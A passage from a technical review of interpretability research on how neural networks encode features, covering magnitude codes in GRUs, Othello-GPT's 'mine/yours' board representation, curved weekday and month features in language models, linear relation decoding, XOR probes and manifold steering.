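| One scale per position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Only the magnitude code works in the networks with 48 and 64 units. It also scores highly in the larger networks, but this is weaker evidence for it because the linear accounts work there too. Csordás and colleagues think the scaling formula can imitate the larger networks' code because it lets each unit decay at a different rate, which is nearly the same as closing different units at different positions.

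Csordás and colleagues tested whether the zeros arose because the search for subspaces fails in so small a state. They trained more GRUs that received only blank inputs during the repetition, which makes peeling impossible. With 64 units, these networks also solved the task. The intervention on pairs of tokens scored 0.95 on them and the magnitude intervention 0.41, so the search can find subspaces in a network of this size.

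The same control complicates Csordás and colleagues' explanation of the onion code, which is that a linear code must distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position, whereas an onion code needs only 30 directions. The 64-unit networks with blank inputs succeeded with a linear code, so lack of room alone cannot force a network to use magnitudes, and the feedback from its own output matters as well.

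In the 64-unit networks with feedback, a linear probe that read all the positions at once recovered 1% of sequences, and a non-linear probe with a hidden layer recovered 4%. A probe that decoded and removed one token at a time recovered 97%. An ordinary probe, even a non-linear one, can therefore miss information that is present.

### Three digits on one line

The decimal number 3.52 is a code of the same kind. It holds three digits on a single line: a 3 at scale 1, a 5 at scale 0.1 and a 2 at scale 0.01. Adding 0.3 gives 3.82, which changes the second digit from 5 to 8 and leaves the others alone. This is the same operation as the magnitude intervention, since 0.3 is the difference between the new digit and the old one, multiplied by the scale for the second position. (In the GRU, a symbol's direction identifies it, whereas a digit has only its size.)

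As in the two-letter code with lengths 1 and 0.1, composition still works as addition (3.52 is 3 + 0.5 + 0.02), but intensity does not work as scaling, because multiplying the 0.5 by ten turns it into a 5 in the first position. No threshold can pick out the second digit either, so one has to subtract the first digit to read it, as the GRU does.

The onion code even fits the formula x = Σ fᵢWᵢ. Each combination of symbol and position can have its own vector Wᵢ, with fᵢ equal to 1 if the combination occurs and 0 otherwise. But the vectors for "A in the first position" and "A in the second position" are parallel, so every linear probe that responds to one also responds to the other. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the code represents these features linearly, but they are not linearly accessible.

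"Magnitude, not direction" slightly idealises the GRU result, because a token's direction also turns with its position if units decay at different rates. If two units keep 0.4 and 0.6 of their value at each step, the vector (1, 1) becomes (0.4, 0.6) after one step and (0.064, 0.216) after three, a turn of 17 degrees. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) found a similar turn in an LSTM, another kind of gated recurrent network, that had learned to repeat 30,000 common English words sound by sound. The later a sound came in the word, the less it changed the state, as in an onion code. But the direction of the change also depended on the sound's position, and it differed more between positions that were further apart.

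Momeni and colleagues therefore tried an intervention that shrinks a sound's vector and also rotates it by an angle proportional to the sound's position. This produced the intended word more often than either the original onion intervention or one based on subspaces. A control experiment showed that the improvement came from the rotation, not the extra parameters. The vector's size thus helps encode position in a second type of network, one trained on real words.

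Csordás and colleagues note that an onion code is suited to reading out a sequence in order or in reverse, but not to retrieving arbitrary items from it. Numerical precision also limits its capacity. At the toy version's ratio of 0.4, the ninth token is 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.0007 times the size of the first, while a number in the 16-bit format bf16 has only two or three significant digits. GRUs learned onion codes easily even in this format, possibly because many units hold redundant copies.

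### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves such as "C4". The training data for this network, Othello-GPT, included neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

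To test whether the network represented the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of tiles, not much better than the roughly 27% that linear probes misclassified on an untrained network. The best non-linear probe, which had one hidden layer, misclassified 1.7%. Non-linear probes misclassified more than 25% of tiles on an untrained network, so they were not simply computing the board from the list of moves.

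Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network now predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have reached that board. They concluded that the network used a non-linear representation of the board.

Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the Othello paper, expected the code to be non-linear. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes their discussion and how Nanda settled it. He noticed a neuron that responded to white on tile D1 and black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. This would make sense if the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather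 than its colour. Such a code would suit Othello-GPT because it predicts moves for both players, and swapping the colour of every disc on a board would turn black's legal moves into white's.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. These probes reached 99% accuracy, compared with at most 75% for probes trained on colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracies for the new labels, and reports that a linear probe succeeded even in a one-layer version of the network.

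The colour probes failed because colour is a product of two features. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc is black if m·p = 1 and white if m·p = −1. This is XOR in another notation, and no linear readout of m and p can compute it. The direction for "mine" means black when black is to move and white when white is to move, so the two cancel out over a whole game. Nanda found that a linear colour probe trained only on odd-numbered moves was nearly perfect on those moves, and worked reasonably well on the others once he flipped its output. The scores of the ordinary colour probes also make sense, because about half the tiles are empty on average over a game. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of every disc would therefore be right about 75% of the time.

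A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product itself, and Nanda suspects this is what happened. The intervention by Li and colleagues could still succeed because p is fixed on any single move, so changing a disc's colour is the same as changing its owner. Their experiment showed that the network uses information about the board, but not how the network encodes it.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer. They counted as errors the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed. The average was 0.10 errors per board with their method and 0.12 with the earlier one, compared with 2.72 without intervention.

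The linear description also made it easier to trace how the network works out the board. Since the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts, a linear readout splits into one contribution from each part. The first layer's attention heads, which copy information between positions, turn each move into a vector that points almost directly opposite the "empty" direction for that tile, with an average cosine of −0.86. The network thus copies the moves already played to mark their tiles as occupied. Late in a game, however, the network often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board was correct, so the board does not fully explain how it predicts moves.

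A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong feature. But a researcher could use this reasoning to explain away any non-linear code. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron's code is linear if squared distance counts as the feature, but non-linear if distance does. In Othello, evidence beyond the accuracy of the probes supported the choice of feature. The new directions also controlled the network's moves, and some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

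The GRU can be redescribed in a similar way, but it would still need a non-linear readout. Reading the state along the direction for symbol A gives the sum of the scales at which A occurs, which is a linear feature. If the scales were decimal, this sum would be 1.01 for a sequence with A in the first and third positions. But the network has to output the symbols one position at a time, so at some point it must separate the positions, which a linear readout cannot do. The task determines what the variables are. Othello's rules leave more freedom in choosing them, because the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move.

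### Clusters and circles without a non-linear code

The shape of a set of activations can mislead in a similar way. Prieto and colleagues' small autoencoders, which arranged the months in a circle, took as input a list f of 10,000 zeros and ones, each recording whether a common word occurred in a passage of Wikipedia. The encoder compresses f into m numbers, x = Wf, and the decoder rebuilds it as ReLU(Wᵀx + b). The encoder is linear by design, so each word has one fixed direction, and no shape among these directions, including the circle, can come from a non-linear code.

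For word i, the decoder computes the following before it applies the ReLU:

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

The sum over all the other words is the interference. Prieto and colleagues show how it can help the network, although accounts of superposition usually treat it as noise that must be kept small or filtered out. Vompa's example uses the words "Christmas" and "December". If the two always occurred together, the autoencoder could give both the same direction, with length 1/√2. When both words are present, each gets ½ from its own signal and ½ from the other's, which adds up to 1. One dimension then stores two words without error, and the squared weights add up to 1 instead of 2. But if "Christmas" occurred alone, both words would get a reading of ½.

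Real words are only partly correlated, so the autoencoder has to balance this sharing against keeping words distinct. Prieto and colleagues first studied this balance with 12 artificial features, correlated in a ring so that neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder placed the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, so an active feature made its partner's reading negative and the ReLU set that reading to zero. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

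Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, encourages features to share dimensions. When the features share m dimensions, the squared weights add up to about m, whereas filtering out the interference requires a total close to the number of features. In the autoencoders trained on Wikipedia, related words such as verbs, names or sports formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

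A linear decoder (one without a ReLU) recovered the months on their circle with an R² of 0.98, meaning that it explained 98% of their variation, but this was not typical of the vocabulary. In one autoencoder with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a non-linear decoder.

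The reconstruction of some words depended heavily on the other words in the passage. The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, surrounding words such as the band members' surnames improved the reconstruction. When similar passages did not mention the Beatles, the ReLU and a negative bias prevented a false positive.

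The experiment cannot show that the circles in language models form the same way, because its linear encoder ruled out the alternatives from the start.

### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Prieto and colleagues concede that shared statistics do not explain every circle. Small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, also arrange numbers in circles. In Prieto and colleagues' version of the task, each pair of numbers appears only once in all the data, so no two numbers occur together more often than chance.

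To account for such cases, they distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as "this word is *cat*". This definition doesn't require the directions for different words to form a pattern, so any pattern must come from correlations in the data and a shortage of dimensions. A value-coding feature is a number that a linear readout returns, such as a city's latitude or the cosine of an angle. Plotting two such numbers against each other can produce a map or a circle even if the network has more dimensions than it needs.

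Prieto and colleagues built a second example to test this. They trained a small network on the relative positions of the 1,000 largest cities in the United States, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The network can compute these positions by subtracting coordinates, so storing coordinates helps with the task. Linear probes trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the value-coding directions of the city vectors, less than a tenth of the dimensions, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions instead, it fell to 22%. In the modular addition network, the same two changes reduced accuracy from 100% to 94% and 3%, respectively.

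The distinction suggests that researchers could find out where a circle comes from by checking whether the items on it occur together in a matching pattern. The months in a large language model are a hard case, because their names do occur together in such a pattern but the model may also need to calculate with them. Prieto and colleagues leave separating these two possible causes in realistic models to future work.

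### Looking for the same codes in pretrained models

The GRU experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a magnitude code, but not how common such codes are. There is reason to expect fewer of them in transformers, because transformers can attend to earlier tokens and do not need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. Csordás and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that large language models might use them anyway. These models have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, and the onion code appeared when space was short. The question of how common these codes are also matters for state-space models, newer recurrent networks that compete with transformers and keep a state of fixed size.

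Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) stated in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that there was no known example of a non-linearly coded causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A causal variable here is a quantity the model uses, so that changing its value inside the model changes the output accordingly. They knew of the weekday circle but counted it as multi-dimensional and linear. A circle lies in a plane, and a researcher can swap the contents of a plane with an ordinary interchange intervention.

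The same reasoning applies to most of the other candidates. Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey lists counterexamples from pretrained language models that are mainly circles and spirals, including spirals for numbers and for the elements of the periodic table. A spiral can also lie within a linear subspace of a few dimensions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites another candidate, a 2021 finding by White and colleagues that a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than a linear one with the same number of parameters. This is evidence only about what a probe can read from the network. As the colour probes for Othello showed, a non-linear probe can do better by combining linear features that the network stores separately.

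*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) later looked for a magnitude code in a transformer. It tested whether five attention heads that write a token's position into the residual stream encode that position in the size of the vectors they write. The size correlated only weakly with position (at most 0.31 in absolute value). Instead, the vectors moved along a smooth curve in two fixed dimensions as the position advanced.

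None of these candidates is a variable that a pretrained language model has been shown to use and that no linear subspace can isolate. The lack of an example is only moderate evidence that there are none, because most searches have used methods that can find only linearly represented variables. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and syntax that all assume a linear map will reveal the relevant variables, if the model has them. That assumption would have failed in the 48-unit GRUs, where the search for subspaces scored 0.00 although the networks repeated 95% of sequences correctly. Csordás and colleagues kept looking because they knew that the tokens had to be somewhere in the state. In a large language model, researchers usually cannot be sure that the variable exists, so a failed search could equally mean that it does not.

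## Circles and other shapes observed in language models

Researchers do not know in advance which features a pretrained language model has, so they need a way to recognise curved ones when searching for them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues describe such a search, which found the circles of weekdays and months. They also showed, by editing activations, that a model can use such a circle to work out dates. Other studies from the same years recovered places, dates and many facts with purely linear methods. Some of the measurements cannot distinguish a straight line from a curve, which is partly why these findings conflict less than they seem to.

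### When a plane holds one feature

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so a plane that carries information is not necessarily a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. They call the first kind separable, with latitude and longitude as their example, and the second kind a mixture, as with dog breeds that each have their own direction. They count a feature as multi-dimensional only if it is irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split in either way.

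Real activations rarely meet such definitions exactly, so the paper replaces them with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information between the two parts, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations of the axes. In a plane, the calculation tries 1,000 angles. A low score means that some rotation makes the parts nearly independent. The ε-mixture index is

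M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. It looks for a narrow band that contains as many of the points as possible, and reports their share. A high score suggests a mixture, because in those cases the feature leaves one direction unused.

*Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of online reading notes, gives the example of a plane in which 60% of the points use one axis and 40% use the other. A band along the first axis contains 60% of the points, so the mixture index is about 0.60. Seven equally common weekdays spaced evenly around a circle would have an index of only 2/7, or about 0.29, at the paper's setting of ε = 0.1, because a band that narrow can contain at most two of them. Most of the candidates from GPT-2 had a mixture index above 0.4 and a separability index below 0.2, so they looked reducible by both measures.

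Both scores depend only on where the points lie, so twelve separate month features arranged in a circle, like those in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, could also look irreducible. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are statistical and do not involve interventions.

### The search through two models

The candidates came from sparse autoencoders. An SAE with only two directions for a circle has to use both of them for every point, which its sparsity penalty discourages. With more directions available, it does better to spread them around the circle and use the few nearest to each point. Engels and colleagues confirmed this on artificial circles: an SAE with ten directions arranged them around the rim. Neighbouring directions of this kind have high cosine similarity, which suggests a way to find them:

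1. Group the SAE's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild each activation using only the directions in one group, and leave out the activations for which none of them is active.
3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Then plot pairs of components and calculate the two scores.

Researchers divided about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and looked at roughly half of the groups. In three of them, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century were arranged in order around a circle. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 groups by a combination of the two scores, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. The ranking depends on how the scores are combined, and another reasonable rule put the months 105th.

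In Mistral 7B, a larger model, a similar search of 65,536 directions gave about 2,700 groups. The team inspected about 2,000 of them and again found groups for days and months. "Winter" fell between December and January, and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, which set the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone, which Olah's conditions allow.

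The search found no other clearly irreducible features in Mistral. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether few exist, most need more than two dimensions, or their clustering missed them. Researchers have since used different methods to find other curves, including a helix that represents numbers and a curve that represents character counts.

### Editing the starting day

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 weekday questions, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month questions, such as "Four months from January is". Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 weekday and 143 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

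Of the 19 months Mistral got wrong, 17 were one month too early. This pattern would be natural if the model computed a position on a circle and fell slightly short, but any method that keeps the months in order could produce it.

In the main experiment, the researchers edited the activation at the position of the starting day. They first reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the points (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α numbers the days from 0 to 6. To change Monday to Thursday, they adjusted the part of the activation that determines the map's output so that the output became Thursday's point, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. Without this averaging, other traces of Monday could have interfered with the result.

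They measured success as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day. Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, so a negative difference means the new answer is more likely. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference over 294 weekday edits was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 for the new answer. In the early layers of both models, editing the circle had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. Editing the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five components. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the end of the prompt.

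This is good evidence that two dimensions are enough to give the model its starting day, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on only those two, because the edit replaced the rest of the activation with an average.

The circle from the SAE search also worked, though less strongly, averaging −2.01 at layer 8. It transferred better to other layers. At layer 6 it scored −2.32, while the circle fitted to the date questions at layer 8 had no effect (0.03). The SAE learned its directions from general text, so the circle is not just a product of fitting a map to 49 questions.

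The team also moved Mistral's activation to points across the plane, at 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. A model with a separate threshold for each day could behave the same way, since each threshold would select a wedge of the plane. The test therefore supports a code based on angle, but it does not show that Mistral performs a rotation.

Engels and colleagues also found a less direct hint of how Mistral forms the answer. Principal components at the end of the prompt showed no circle. They then used linear regression to remove everything that the starting day alone or the number of days alone could explain, and what remained at layer 25 formed a clear circle of answers. They took this as a sign that the later layers might use trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular addition do.

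### Between one day and the next

The weekdays in these plots form seven clusters with nothing between them. Olah had suggested that intermediate values would be evidence for one continuous feature rather than seven separate features that occur in related contexts. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the weekdays. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

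This fits a continuous feature, but seven separate features could produce the same pattern. If "very late on Monday" activated the Monday direction strongly and the Tuesday direction weakly, their sum would also fall between the two. The team did not set activations to these intermediate points and check whether the model treated them as times of day.

In a revised version of the paper, Engels and colleagues accept Olah's distinction: their circles are linear, because each lies within a linear subspace of a few dimensions, but not one-dimensional. The revision accordingly keeps the sum and changes its terms:

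x = Σ Vᵢfᵢ

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and Vᵢ maps that list into its own subspace, almost perpendicular to the others. The paper proves that an activation still has room for exponentially many such features, but the exponent in this guarantee shrinks with the square of the number of dimensions per feature. If the guarantee is close to the true limit, a network can fit far more features by using as few dimensions as possible for each one.

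### Places and dates along straight lines

Time and place are natural candidates for curved features because they vary continuously. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, nevertheless found that linear probes read them well. They ran the names of places, people and works through Meta's Llama-2 models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained probes to predict coordinates or dates. For comparison, they trained non-linear probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons. The table gives R² on fresh examples for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

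| What the probe predicts | Linear | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location, places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location, places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Across three model sizes, the non-linear probe was worse in 9 of the 18 comparisons and never better by more than 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them.

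An accurate linear probe for dates rules out a full circle, which has no axis that keeps the values in order, but it does not rule out an arc. Suppose that dates were spread evenly along a half circle, at the points (cos θ, sin θ) with θ running from 0 to π. The best linear prediction of θ would use cos θ alone and have an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. A perfect non-linear probe could add only about 0.014, roughly as much as a non-linear probe added for places worldwide. Modell and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century on a curve in GPT-2.

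Gurnee and Tegmark also raised the possibility that a model stores only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe for latitude could then add up these directions, each weighted by the country's latitude, and the map would exist only in the probe. They tested this by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. The average error for places in the missing country rose from 0.071 to 0.164 in the largest model, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country on the correct side of the map, but not in the correct spot. This makes the simplest version of the country explanation unlikely, though a model could still use a hierarchy of regions that cross borders.

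They also found evidence that the smallest model uses dates. When they set the output of a single neuron to different values, the model changed the decade it predicted for a famous song, a film and a book.

### Relations that a matrix can approximate

A strong probe can learn a task on its own, as the non-linear probes for disc colour in Othello probably did. One safeguard is a control task, in which the same probe has to learn arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the original task reveals little about the model. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) took a linear approximation from the model itself instead of training a probe.

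Their subject was relations such as "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet. Let s be the activation for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and F(s) the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". F passes through many non-linear layers, but near any one example a matrix can approximate it. This matrix, the Jacobian, records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Averaging it over eight examples gives

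F(s) ≈ βWs + b,

where the constant β corrects for W being too small. The researchers then asked how often this formula gave the model's own answer for new subjects. They also ran it in reverse, to calculate what to add to the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would predict "guitar".

They tested 47 relations on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model's answer for most subjects. When they chose the layer and other settings to make the edits work best, relations with accurate formulas also tended to allow successful edits (correlation 0.84). For a company's chief executive, however, no linear method they tried matched more than 6% of the model's answers, although GPT-J correctly named 69 chief executives.

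This failure could occur even if the model does not store chief executives on a curve. The formula has to approximate everything between the middle layer and the output, so it also fails if the name is not yet present at the middle layer and later layers have to retrieve it. Hernandez and colleagues suggest something similar for the hardest relations, those whose answers are names of people or companies. The range of such names may be too large for one layer to encode linearly.

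Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training text. They applied the same method to 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a model family with public training data, and counted how often each subject appeared in the same stretch of text as its object. In the OLMo models, the correlation between this count and the success of edits was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object. Edits worked at least 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in the larger OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo.

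The study did not test whether frequency is the cause, which would require changing how often certain pairs appear in the training text. In saved copies of the OLMo models from earlier in training, relations with frequent pairs were already close to linear after 41 billion of about 2 trillion training tokens, so a long training run is not what makes them linear. Frequency also correlated with how accurately a model recalled the relation, and Merullo and colleagues could not rule out that rare facts have linear structure that is harder to find.

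### Hierarchies inside a domain

The linear theory of hierarchies by Park and colleagues covers single words at the last layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) examined the middle layers and longer names. The team studied places, people, organisations, living things and research topics, and fitted a separate linear map for each level of each domain's hierarchy. One map, for example, led from cities to countries. Running a map in reverse gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan".

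They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested the directions on the others. For places, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the parent whose direction best matched the activation was the correct one 93% of the time for organisations, 89% for people, 72% for living things, 68% for places and 52% for research topics.

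Editing was less reliable. Subtracting "part of France" from the activation for Paris and adding "part of Germany" should make the model favour Germany. Such edits succeeded 67% of the time for places but only 35% for research topics. For living things in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B model, the directions identified the right parent 80% of the time, but edits worked only 12% of the time, on a somewhat different set of examples.

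Maps from one domain often identified parents in another, but using these maps to edit the model in the other domain mostly failed, and for some pairs of domains it almost never succeeded. The hierarchy is therefore linear in that each parent has a usable direction within its own domain, but there is no single "is a kind of" direction. Maps that kept 150 to 250 dimensions worked best. This is a small fraction of the model's several thousand dimensions, but far more than a weekday circle needs.

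### Waves in principal component plots

Circles and arcs in a plot of principal components can also come from features that are all single directions. Suppose a model represents the years 1900 to 1999 with 99 yes-or-no features, "later than 1900", "later than 1901" and so on, whose directions are perpendicular and equal in length. The activation for each year is the sum of the directions that apply, which is the formula x = Σ fᵢWᵢ with each fᵢ equal to 0 or 1. A linear probe can read the year exactly by counting the active features.

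If j numbers the years from 0 to 99, the first two principal components of these activations are, apart from their scale,

u = cos(π(j + ½)/100) and cos(2π(j + ½)/100) = 2u² − 1.

The second component is a quadratic function of the first, so a plot of the two is U-shaped. Together they account for 76% of the variation, and the remaining components are higher-frequency waves. The model itself does not encode years as waves, since none of its 99 features is a wave. The points do lie on a curve, but the method of analysis produces the waves because neighbouring years have similar activations.

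The circle of years in GPT-2 should be interpreted with particular caution because years do not repeat, and Engels and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the circle. They cite an earlier study that found numbers from 0 to 100 arranged in a U shape that had no causal effect. There is stronger evidence that models use the weekday circle, because editing it changed their answers.

### A linear probe for XOR

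Linear probes can also read features that have no obvious use. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks (2024) set out to disprove a suggestion by Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that models which linearly represent two features often represent their XOR as well. Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. A linear probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B read one such feature, the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*", almost perfectly.

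A probe can score 75% on XOR without an XOR direction by detecting whether at least one feature is present, which is correct for three of the four combinations. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe scored no higher than 75%, so the original result depended on what the model had learned. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model, with product reviews, also reached only 75%. The original data set had only 3,000 statements, while the activations had 5,120 dimensions. After other commenters questioned some scores below 50% from the shuffled model, Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs.

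One of the commenters, Hoagy, proposed that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Some attention heads might contribute to both, for example, and have less capacity for each when both are needed. A little algebra shows why this would be enough. Let

x = aW₁ + bW₂ + ab·e,

where e is a small extra vector that appears only when both features are present. Since a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, a probe can read it as soon as e points out of the plane of W₁ and W₂. However short e is, the probe can compensate with a large weight, as long as the noise along that direction is smaller still. Without e, no linear probe for XOR could work. An accurate one therefore shows that composition as addition does not hold exactly, but the deviation may be tiny and the model may never use it.

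Such directions could still mislead other probes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth only on statements without "not". "True" and "true XOR negated" always agree on these statements, so the probe relies on both. They always disagree on negated statements, so if both directions were equally prominent, they would cancel and the probe would do no better than chance. If the XOR direction were a tenth as long, the reading of a probe that weighted each direction by its length would fall only from 1.01 to 0.99. In Marks's plots, the XOR appeared only from the sixth principal component on, while the two original features appeared in the first and third. A probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements did noticeably worse on negated ones.

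## Intervening along curves, and how free the mapping may be

Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving its activation from one weekday's point on a circle to another's. This would work with just seven well-placed points, so the model might not use the curve that joins them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tests the curve itself by comparing steering along it with steering in a straight line. The method needs a non-linear map between activations and the variable they encode, which raises another problem because a sufficiently flexible map can make any network appear to run any algorithm.

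### Two routes between the same days

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar ones about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They recorded activations at layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 principal components, and averaged them across questions with the same correct answer. The average for Friday, for example, includes both "four days after Monday" and "one day after Thursday". They then joined the averages in order with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces.

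They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the seven days, with one extra category for all other words. They measured how far apart two sets of probabilities p and q are with the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)),

which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities that do not overlap. The outputs for weekdays formed a loop, because the model leaves a little probability on the days next to the right one. Suppose it gives 90% to the right day and 5% to each neighbour. The outputs for two successive days are then 0.76 apart, those for days two apart are 0.97 apart, and those for days three apart are 1 apart. If the model were always certain, every pair of days would be equally far apart and the outputs would have no order.

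To steer from one day to another, the researchers replaced the activation with points on a path between the two averages, h₀ and h₁. As t goes from 0 to 1, the two kinds of path are

straight line: π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁
along the curve: π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two days along the curve, and s maps a position to an activation. The two paths have the same endpoints and differ only in between.

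Wurgaft and colleagues tested 50 points on each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which they call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single day, month, letter or age.

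The table compares the two routes. The correlations measure how well distances between activations match distances along the output curve. The departures are the total distance the steered outputs strayed from the output curve, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
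| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve's advantage is partly built in, because the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. When we steer along it from Monday to Thursday, the model has, at those two points, roughly the activation it normally has when the answer is Tuesday or Wednesday, so we would expect it to give those answers.

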